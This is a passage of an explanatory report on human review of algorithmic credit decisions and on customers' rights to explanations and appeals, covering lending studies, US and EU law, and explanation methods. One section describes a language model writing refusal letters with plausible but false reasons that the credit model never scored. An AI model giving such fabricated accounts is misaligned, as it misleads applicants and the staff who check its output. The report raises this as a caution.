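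*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) argues that people can improve on a model even when they have the same information. The researchers used records from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, an American platform through which investors funded personal loans. LendingClub picked some borrowers at random for verification by a person, even when its process did not require a review. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

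Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The size of the reviewers' adjustment also helped predict who would default, beyond what the model had predicted. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether the higher rates had themselves caused defaults by making loans harder to repay. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly recognised risk that the model had missed.

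The reviewers probably did not have the same information as the model. *FedIncome* (2026), a paper on estimating borrowers' incomes, explains that LendingClub marked an income as "verified" if documents such as payslips, tax returns or bank statements supported it. A reviewer with a payslip has information that a model using the stated income lacks. The result therefore supports document checks, but it is weaker evidence that people use the same data better than a model does.

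Random review in the study also meant that two borrowers with identical credit profiles could pay different rates because only one was randomly assigned to a reviewer. Woo and colleagues think reviewers' caution may explain some of the increase. If so, a borrower who was no riskier than the model estimated would have paid more because of that caution.

### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

In a field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) gave loan evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed them the algorithm's reasons or did not. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, although the size of the benefit differed between the four conditions.

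Co-author Tian Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the benefit came from a fairly small number of corrections. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but it helped them choose better cases in which to disagree. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The useful signal was self-contradiction, the researchers' term for when the factors an algorithm highlights don't fit together. For example, a model might recommend declining an applicant while listing her ten years with one employer among its main reasons. An evaluator who sees only "decline" can't notice this. Evaluators who merely weighed the evidence differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but their disagreements didn't add value.

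According to Lu, the evaluators reduced wrong declines without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is valuable evidence for customers because most lending studies measure only profits or defaults. The result should be treated with some caution, since counting wrong declines requires repayment outcomes for people a lender would normally refuse.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, run with an Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only a large amount of information, or only the machine's explanations, did not improve on the machine's decisions. Those who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and also narrowed the gap between men and women. The researchers think seeing new information next to the machine's reasons led evaluators to reconsider details they had first overlooked.

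This may help explain why research on explanations has produced conflicting results. A reviewer can notice that an explanation is wrong only if she has enough other information about the applicant. Still, Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the matching results are weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them.

In their summary, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people for cases whose features form no clear pattern. This conflicts with the usual referral band, which does the reverse when it sends an ordinary applicant with a middling score to an underwriter but lets software decide on an unusual applicant with a good score.

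Either approach can be right, depending on which cases the underwriter judges well. If she mainly notices when a model has misjudged an unusual person, the bank should spend more of her time on exceptions. It could compare the results of both approaches before choosing.

### A close look at one small-business lender

The most detailed evidence on individual reviewers comes from *The Value of Man in AI Man*, in which Xia Chen and three co-authors studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Between 2021 and mid-2023, its AI decided every application alone. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. It also wanted to reach a wider range of businesses, for which personal knowledge presumably mattered more.

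The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The application then goes to a randomly chosen officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

One study analysed 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the AI. On average, they approved 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for about 25 months, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for about 17 months. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these borrowers.

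Officers' decisions raised the company's profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount borrowed, compared with the AI's recommendations. For a typical loan the difference was close to zero, and the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. Their worst decisions also lost more than their best ones gained. The calculation leaves out the officers' pay, so the average gain may not cover the cost of review.

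The average also depends on what the researchers assume about borrowers the AI would have refused. They assume the company would have lent that money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. This lowers the average interest rate in the AI's hypothetical results from 18.2% to 16.4%, which reduces the AI's profit and makes the officers look better than they would against the AI's own rates.

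#### What helped and what hurt

The researchers were more interested in when officers did well. They searched the officers' written comments for soft information and looked for signs of conflicts of interest, distrust of the AI and tiredness. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed when each circumstance was present. A figure of +0.5 means an extra 500 yuan of profit per 100,000 yuan borrowed.

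| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference, in % of amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.5 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote an unusually long comment | 25% | +0.4 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
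| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals that day | 41% | −0.7 |
| Local staff work in a remote area that officers rarely visit | 13% | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for documents that the AI had processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Working day next to a public holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.2 |

Personal ties and pressure to approve loans hurt decisions more than any single kind of soft information helped. An officer from the same province as the borrower might know more about them, but the harm from leniency evidently outweighed any benefit from that knowledge. The company had installed a large screen showing officers how many loans their colleagues had approved, and officers approved worse loans when they were behind their colleagues.

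Two of the measures are doubtful. Other outstanding loans are a fact about the borrower, not the officer's attitude, but the researchers treat them as a sign of "algorithm aversion", an unreasonable distrust of software, because the AI should be better at such complicated cases. The researchers also count a request for documents that the AI has already processed as aversion, though a careful reviewer should check the original bank statement against what the software extracted. Such a request may indicate a difficult case, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the factors together.

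#### The dispute over the comparison

The researchers could not observe what would have happened under the AI's terms, so they had to estimate it. Their own example shows how much the result depends on that estimate. The AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Because the AI's line was half as large, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under it. They calculate a profit of 5,933 yuan under the officer's terms and 3,491 under the AI's, so the officer appears to have added profit equal to 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

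But if the borrower had drawn the full 100,000 that the AI's credit line allowed, the AI's profit would have doubled to about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1%. The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with larger credit lines usually borrow more, but that could partly be because officers give larger lines to people who want more money. When they assumed instead that borrowers draw the same amount up to the AI's limit, their results became much weaker.

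Miao Liu of Boston College made a different objection in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI Man*. The paper assumes that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up with the payments, the calculation assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. It therefore understates the damage in the cases where an officer's generosity did the most harm.

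The researchers repeated their analysis using only loans that did not default, and most results held. This only partly answers Liu's objection, because it excludes the loans the objection is about. He suggests looking directly at late payments and predicting how they would change under the AI's terms.

Liu also objects that the sample contains only approved loans. The company told the researchers that privacy law prevents it from keeping files on rejected applicants. If officers approved people mainly when they had heard something favourable, the sample may overstate the value of soft information. The company says that officers rarely refuse applicants whom the AI recommends, which would limit the problem, but Liu asks for figures to support this.

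The outcome measure also leaves out how the loan affects the borrower. The company nearly always recovers the money it lends, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. A loan can therefore be profitable even if it is disastrous for the borrower's family. An officer who approves someone against the AI's advice may look successful because of how the company collects its debts.

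These objections weaken the claim that officers improve profits on average. They matter less for the comparison between officers in different situations, although Liu warns that errors in the calculation could affect that too. It is plausible that favouritism and approval targets lead to worse loans, particularly since Jansen and colleagues found signs of similar conflicts in a randomised experiment.

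### When the file contains the answer

Researchers can avoid selective labels by studying work where the documents show whether a decision was right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) does this with debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. If the person being sued doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Only 6% of people sued in debt collection cases there respond, so the court's own check may be the only one.

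Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. For one study, trained law students re-examined 188 cases that had passed this human review and in which the court had granted judgment. The study found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. In another 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required corrections first.

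The team then built an assistant from a language model. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. The team tested it with 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes for each case. The students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The benefit was greatest when they had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. They also caught 94% of the cases in which a company had asked for more money than its complaint allowed, compared with 61% for students without the assistant.

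This shows that AI can improve a person's review, but it doesn't show that a person improves the AI's answers. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The small difference between the assistant alone and students with the assistant was not statistically significant. On one requirement, the assistant did slightly better alone.

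The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still showed automation bias. For several requirements, they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Highlighted passages make checking quicker, but a reviewer still has to notice when the assistant has left out the important passage.

The results probably apply more to new staff than to experienced ones. The students also had more than twice as long as the court's staff, and even without help they rejected defective cases more readily than the court had. Only 11 of the evaluated cases had defects serious enough to be rejected outright, and students with the assistant caught nine of them, while those without it caught eight. A larger trial with court staff would show whether the benefit holds under a four-minute limit.

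The result should apply best to claims that depend on documents, such as whether a policy was in force when a pipe burst. It is weak evidence about disputed facts outside the file, such as who lives in a claimant's home. To settle those, the reviewer has to phone someone or visit, and an assistant that speeds up the file search helps mainly by giving her time to do so.

### Conditions under which review helps

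The most promising reason to involve a person is that they can obtain private information. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using recorded data, but the officers used striking facts, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, to decide where to ask questions. This suggests having the model assess the recorded data and the officer investigate unusual figures. An underwriter who can see only the model's inputs and is not allowed to contact the applicant has little chance to contribute.

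Reviewers also need incentives that reward good decisions. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to base half of its officers' evaluation on the default rate of their loans and half on the number they approved. Soft information then became more valuable, and hometown ties and remote locations did less harm. But tiredness, the pressure of being behind colleagues and the supposed signs of distrust in the AI did more harm. The company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes. A lender that keeps an approval target alongside a quality target will probably still have some of the old problem.

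Reviewers may avoid looking at a model's reasons even when they are available. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Explanations that revealed a penalty for non-White or female borrowers had made participants more likely to override the AI, so those with money at stake may have preferred not to know. A bank should therefore show reviewers the reasons automatically, along with the applicant's documents.

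If an applicant's employer closes, an underwriter who reads the news can act before any missed payment appears in the data. After a wider economic shock, a bank has grounds to refer more cases to underwriters until it has checked and adjusted its model. The extra cases should be those where the model has become unreliable, because underwriters can't review everything.

These studies give no grounds to expect that an underwriter's review will improve decisions when she has the same data as a good model, isn't shown the reasons for its output, earns commission and works in a stable economy. The law may still require the bank to provide a review, but the bank shouldn't count it as protection against the model's mistakes.

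## What the customer must be told

An applicant may catch a mistake that neither the model nor the reviewer detected, because she knows her own salary and why she missed a payment. Whether she can do so depends on what the lender tells her.

A customer whose application is refused may want an explanation to understand the decision, to learn what she could change before applying again (recourse), or to show that the decision was wrong (a challenge). She needs different facts for recourse than for a challenge, because only a challenge disputes the decision.

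### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a bank with a single cut-off of 10% declines an application for an €8,000 car loan because its model estimates the applicant's risk of default at 12%. She earns €2,400 a month, or €28,800 a year, but software misread the monthly pay on her payslip as €2,000, so the model used an annual income of €24,000. Her credit file also shows two missed payments.

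| Purpose | What the bank could write |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Our software declined your application because it estimated your risk of default at 12%, and we lend only below 10%. The main reasons were your missed payments and your income. |
| Recourse | We would have approved the same loan if your annual income had been €27,000. We would also have approved a loan of €6,000. |
| Challenge | Our software read an annual income of €24,000 from your payslip, and the credit bureau reported missed payments in March and April. No employee checked these figures. Tell us if any of them is wrong or if we have missed something. |

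The first text is accurate and easy to follow, but she would probably conclude from it that €28,800 is too little. The second happens to expose the error because she already earns more than €27,000. If the bank had expressed the same fact as needing €3,000 more, she might have started looking for a better-paid job. The third lets her spot the misread payslip at once, but if the figures had been right, it would not have helped her see how to qualify.

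Recourse advice is also less dependable than it sounds. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it often doesn't account for how one fact about a person affects another. A new job might raise the applicant's income but reset her length of employment, which could make her score worse. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. And at a bank with a referral band, a higher income might only get her file to an underwriter, so the bank could promise her a review but not an approval.

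Recourse is mostly useless for an insurance claim, because the policyholder can't change how her pipe burst. She needs to know which policy condition the insurer thinks she failed to meet, and on what evidence.

### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that takes adverse action to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them (U.S. Code, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*). Adverse action includes refusing to lend substantially the amount requested. A lender that offers $3,000 to someone who asked for $8,000 may therefore have this duty if she doesn't accept the offer.

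The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which includes the official commentary, the lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. Several rules govern the reasons:

- The lender must state the principal reasons. The CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.
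- It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.
- If a score produced the refusal, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal one because it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.
- If a fixed rule produced the refusal, such as a recent bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor.
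- If the score fell in a referral band and an underwriter then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and her assessment.

These rules help applicants understand a decision more than they help them challenge it. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The applicant with the misread payslip could get a lawful notice that lists "income" and never learn about the €24,000. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, but the lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires.

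The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how these duties apply to AI and complex models on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Circular 2022-03 concerned credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 concerned lenders that take their reasons from sample forms. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB called the step "not necessarily final" and left open whether it would restore any of its withdrawn guidance, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

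The withdrawal didn't remove the duty, because Congress put the right to specific reasons in the statute itself. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, and the bureau kept that wording in its July 2026 changes to its discrimination rules. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the 2022 circular said that a lender can't excuse non-compliance by calling its technology too complicated or opaque to understand. That follows from the statute anyway, since a lender that doesn't know why its model rejected an application can't give the applicant the specific reasons. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders and a sign to applicants that the regulator was paying attention. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

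### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

Under the GDPR, a customer can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

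The Court held that the bureau had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The right exists so that people can understand a decision well enough to express their view and contest it. An applicant who receives the thirty weights of a logistic regression has complete information about the model but probably can't tell why she was refused. Even a statistician would struggle to work out the reason from a model with hundreds of decision trees.

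The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, for example "We would have approved you with an income of €27,000." Such an explanation is more useful for getting approved later than for challenging the decision. But the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of the personal data the bureau or bank holds on her, so she can find out about the €24,000 if she asks.

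Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in advance for all such cases. The review keeps the material from competitors while someone independent checks the claim of secrecy. However, the customer may have to wait for the decision, so the review is little help to someone who needs a car this month.

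### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns automated decisions, so a bank can try to avoid it by having an underwriter make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap by covering decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, even if a person makes them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the customer considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

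The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. It also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes those that check health insurance claims.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like the high-risk duties that have since been postponed to December 2027. It is in a different chapter from those duties, so it seems to have kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk was also postponed. A bank can therefore argue that no customer can use the right before December 2027, and a customer who needs an explanation sooner would do better to rely on the GDPR.

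### How lenders get reasons out of a complex model

A model made of hundreds of decision trees does not assign fixed points to each input as a scorecard does, so the lender has to test how its output responds when the inputs change. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "approved if income were €3,000 higher".

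One common form of attribution, Shapley values, comes from game theory. Suppose the bank's model gives a risk of 5% to someone with an average income and an average payment record. With the applicant's recorded income and an average payment record the risk is 6%. With an average income and her missed payments it is 8%, and with both of her own values it is 12%. The effect of each fact depends on the order in which the bank counts them:

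| Fact | Added risk if counted first | Added risk if counted second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded income | 1 point | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| Missed payments | 3 points | 6 points | 4.5 points |

The averages add up to 7 points, the difference between 5% and 12%. By this method, the missed payments are the main reason for the refusal. A counterfactual search, which looks for the smallest change that would bring her below 10%, could give a different answer. Since she can't undo a missed payment, the bank might limit the search to things she can change, and the reason given would then be her income. Both answers are correct, but only the one about income leads her towards the misread payslip.

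Even a simple scorecard can produce different reasons for a denial, depending on how the lender picks them. The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. In this illustration, a higher score is better, the pass mark is 170, and another applicant scored 125.

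| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 48 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 45 | 44 |

Compared with those who just passed, she lost the most points on debt (18) and missed payments (15). Compared with everyone, she lost the most on credit history (30) and debt (22). People who barely pass tend to have short credit histories too, so hers doesn't set her apart from them. The comparison with those who just passed is probably more useful to her, because it shows what kept her from passing. The commentary also allows any other method with results substantially similar to either, which is a loose standard when the two can differ this much.

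This freedom lets a lender pick whichever true reason is hardest to dispute. Huang and Grote borrow Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" for choosing explanations this way. A lender can reduce the suspicion that it is doing this by choosing its explanation method before it sees any application and using that method for every applicant.

### Why a well-written letter may be wrong

A language model can turn these results into readable prose, but it can also produce convincing reasons without them. If a bank gives it only the application and the word "declined", it will draw on facts that commonly go with refusals. It might write that the applicant has spent too little time in her current job, even if the credit model doesn't use job tenure. The letter would sound reasonable to her and to the employee who approves it, but under Regulation B the reason would be false because the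 credit model never scored that factor.

A language model asked to justify its own recommendation writes new text, which may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation. It is safer for the scoring system to choose the reasons and for the language model only to phrase them. The bank can then check a sample of letters by changing the fact each letter gives as the reason and rescoring the application. If the score hardly changes, the letter probably gives the wrong reason.

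### When an explanation shows that a decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not give the customer grounds for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats contesting a decision as the counterpart of recourse. A customer seeking recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid the loan and wants to change both that and the decision, whereas a customer contesting the decision maintains that she would have repaid and needs evidence.

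They show that common explanation methods rarely supply such evidence. LIME, for example, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Suppose it finds that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. She would reasonably find this absurd, but the formula summarises the model's results for many imaginary applicants similar to her, so the finding shows at most that the model is wrong about one of them. The model's estimate for her could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for a method that looks for facts sufficient to produce the outcome.

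They think that, by the lender's own standards, three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision. The strongest is evidence that the data were incorrect. If the applicant proves that she earns €28,800 and the model approves her at that income, the lender can uphold its refusal only by doubting its own model.

An applicant can also challenge a decision with relevant evidence that the model left out, such as a letter showing that both missed payments happened during a hospital stay. More evidence should on average lead to fewer mistakes, but the bank usually has no model that can assess such a letter. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, the applicant then has to persuade a person, and the outcome may depend on who reads the letter.

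The last is disagreement between equally good models. A bank that trains a model 20 times, varying choices that nobody has a strong reason to make one way or another, might find that 13 versions refuse the applicant and seven approve her. Either the 13 or the seven must be wrong about what her data justify, so a version picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. The split shows how arbitrary the decision was, but it is a weak reason to reverse it, because most versions refuse her. Such splits are also often found among applicants close to the cut-off, and a bank that approved all of those applicants would in effect be moving its cut-off.

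Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the "triggering" standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the "overturn" standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A 13–7 split between models seems to meet only the first, while a corrected salary can meet both. Huang and Grote ask only for the triggering standard, which is sensible because the bank holds most of the remaining evidence. If an applicant had to prove her whole case before anyone opened the file, few challenges would be reviewed.

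They also explain why one counterfactual can't serve both recourse and a challenge. Recourse needs facts the applicant can change, such as savings, while a claim of discrimination usually needs facts she can't change, such as age or sex. Testing each characteristic separately may not be enough. A model might still reject a woman from an ethnic minority if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but approve her if both were. With five such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. Even checking them all could miss discrimination in lending, because a credit model normally has no field for ethnicity. The applicant would have to test a proxy, such as her postcode.

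Huang and Grote therefore propose that customers choose a limited number of questions to put to the model. A caseworker would help, since most people don't know which questions to ask. For the applicant with the misread payslip, however, they would recommend the simpler step of asking her to confirm that the bank's records about her are correct.

### A right to evidence, and what it would cost

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) goes further and proposes a legal right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a customer would have 30 days to request access to a test version, where she could change her inputs up to 50 times and see each result. She would not see the model itself. If a change that should be irrelevant turned a refusal into an approval, the organisation would have to justify the difference.

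Stewart cites 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in support of the proposal. Of the 120 that had ended, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won one of 11. Among those with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains much of the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case could itself count as access to evidence. One person did all the coding, and the number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. The argument from fairness doesn't depend on these statistics, since it is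 hard to dispute a calculation without seeing what went into it.

One drawback of testing is gaming, when applicants change what the model measures without changing their ability to repay. An applicant who learns that the stated purpose of a loan affects her score can state another purpose, but she can't simply state a different salary if the bank verifies it. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so disclosure could widen inequality. The danger is greater for fraud checks, and Stewart would leave the testing of those to licensed representatives.

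Queries also pose a privacy risk, because someone who makes enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Methods that prevent this work only if the bank limits the number of queries, but that limit might stop a customer from finding the error. Organisations can also cheat, for instance by running a fairer model in the test version, so regulators would need to make unannounced checks.

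Stewart expects few people to use the right, because credit reporting disputes in the US amount to about 4% of consumers with active credit each year. Those consumers include many who have not been refused anything, so the share among refused applicants would probably be higher. The expense may be hard to justify for a small credit card, but it is easier to justify for a stopped benefit or a declined mortgage.

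These objections hardly apply to telling a borrower which figures about her the lender used. Seeing her own salary, for example, doesn't show her how the model works, expose anyone else's data or give her a new way to cheat. A lender could print the figures in every refusal letter. Regulation B doesn't require this, and under the GDPR a customer generally has to ask for them.

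## How a customer challenges a decision

Suppose a refusal letter shows that the bank used an income of €24,000. The applicant can reply that she earns €28,800, but correcting the record won't change the refusal unless the bank also decides the application again.

### Facts, judgments and rules

Her complaint about the salary concerns a fact. Other customers accept the facts and object to how the organisation weighed them, or to the rule it applied.

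| What the customer disputes | Example | What could settle it | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The bank read €2,000 a month instead of €2,400 | A payslip | An employee who can correct the file and rerun the application |
| A judgment | Both missed payments fell during a hospital stay | Evidence about her circumstances | An underwriter with authority to depart from the score |
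| A rule | The lender rejects everyone without a green card | Evidence or legal argument about everyone the rule affects | Management, a regulator or a court |

Many complaints are mishandled because the organisation treats them all as disputes about facts. A clerk who checks the hospital patient's file will find that she did miss two payments, and will close the complaint. The applicant who thinks the green-card rule is unfair will get a letter that confirms she has no green card but doesn't address whether the rule is fair.

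Customers often can't tell whether their dispute is about a fact or a rule. A claimant may think an agency got her income wrong when it actually applied a bad formula to the right figure. An employee should therefore sort the complaints and send any objection to a rule to someone who can change it.

### From the letter to an outside body

A complete challenge starts with notice. The bank tells the applicant that it has refused her, that software made the decision, and how she can object. Notice fails if the message goes to an online account she no longer opens, as happened to many claimants in Michigan.

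The customer then needs the data the bank used. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to send a customer her data. If the bank gives her only two weeks to object, her time will run out before it arrives.

Correcting the record means replacing the €24,000 with €28,800 and finding out where the wrong figure came from. The bank may do this but leave the refusal in place, because its software makes decisions only when someone applies. If the mistake came from a credit bureau, it may return with the bureau's next update.

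The customer should also be able to give her own account. A box on a form is enough for a salary, but she needs room to explain something like a hospital stay. She can't do that if the form offers only a menu of reasons, and if the bank feeds her explanation into the same credit model, the model can't use it.

Next, someone who isn't bound by the first decision makes a fresh one. She should ask what the bank ought to decide now, given the new evidence. If she instead asks whether the first refusal was reasonable, the answer for an applicant at 12% will nearly always be yes, because the bank's cut-off is 10%. Even a reviewer with the authority, evidence and time that meaningful review requires can make this mistake.

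The written reasons should address the points the customer raised. If the reply is only "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands", she can't tell whether anyone read the hospital's letter, and an outside body has nothing to check.

A remedy should restore the customer's position as far as possible. If the bank approves the loan after she has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the approval is worth little to her, and the bank would help her more by paying the extra interest. If an organisation has wrongly reported her for fraud, it also has to withdraw the report from every database that received it.

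Finally, the customer can go to an outside body such as an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. This doesn't help if the case costs more than the loan is worth, or if the body can only recommend a change.

People seem to want a way to challenge a decision even when they have no special reason to expect a mistake. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. A right to have a person re-examine a rejection made a system 16 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants added 28 points. The effect of the right to re-examination was nearly the same in systems with more wrongful rejections as in systems with fewer, which suggests that people don't want it only to correct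 errors.

The experiment concerned hiring, and the participants made hypothetical choices. Still, it suggests that a bank can't replace appeals with a more accurate model and expect customers to be satisfied. The participants knew only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked, so an organisation could probably win some goodwill with an appeal that rarely changes a decision.

### Four legal versions of the right

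The newest right is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, which covers consumer credit and applies from 20 November 2026. Where a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) lets the customer ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

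The word "involves" in Article 18(8) is much broader than "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. The car-loan application that scored 6% went to an underwriter, so Article 22 probably doesn't protect the applicant, but Article 18(8) does because a model calculated the score. Article 18(8) isn't limited to refusals, so a customer who was offered less than she asked for can presumably use it too.

Article 18 also sets standards that a customer can hold the lender to. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information, which the lender must verify appropriately. It can't rest exclusively on the customer's credit history or use health data, and social networks don't count as an acceptable external source. The applicant whose payslip was misread can therefore argue that the bank broke a rule. The bank may still lend only if she is likely to repay, so a sympathetic reviewer can't approve a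 loan she plainly can't afford.

If a lender rejects a customer's application, it must tell her without delay and, where applicable, explain that the assessment used automated processing and how she can contest the decision. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different person to carry it out, so the underwriter who rejected the application could also review that decision.

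The safeguards in the UK's Article 22C, part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, apply only to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The article sets no deadlines, though a minister can specify by regulations how and when organisations must provide each safeguard.

Colorado's new Act will let a customer correct wrong personal data and request human review after a consequential decision goes against her. The lender has to provide the review only so far as it is "commercially reasonable", which could exclude the people who most need it. In the earlier arithmetic, even a perfect reviewer added at most €27 to the bank's profit on an €800 loan, while the review cost €40. A lender could call such a review commercially unreasonable, although the calculation leaves out what the applicant loses.

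From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations let a customer opt out before a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision about her. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

Someone with an unusual history, such as a recent immigrant, may prefer to opt out and have a person decide from the start. Most other customers will probably find the appeal more useful, because they don't know in advance that software will misjudge them. Neither will help many people in lending, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what banks collect from people who apply for personal loans.

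| Right | When it applies | What the customer can obtain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing | Explanation, a chance to give her view, review | No deadline and no requirement for a new reviewer |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest | No rights if a person took a real part |
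| Colorado | Software materially influenced a consequential decision against her | Correction of personal data, human review | Review only if "commercially reasonable" |
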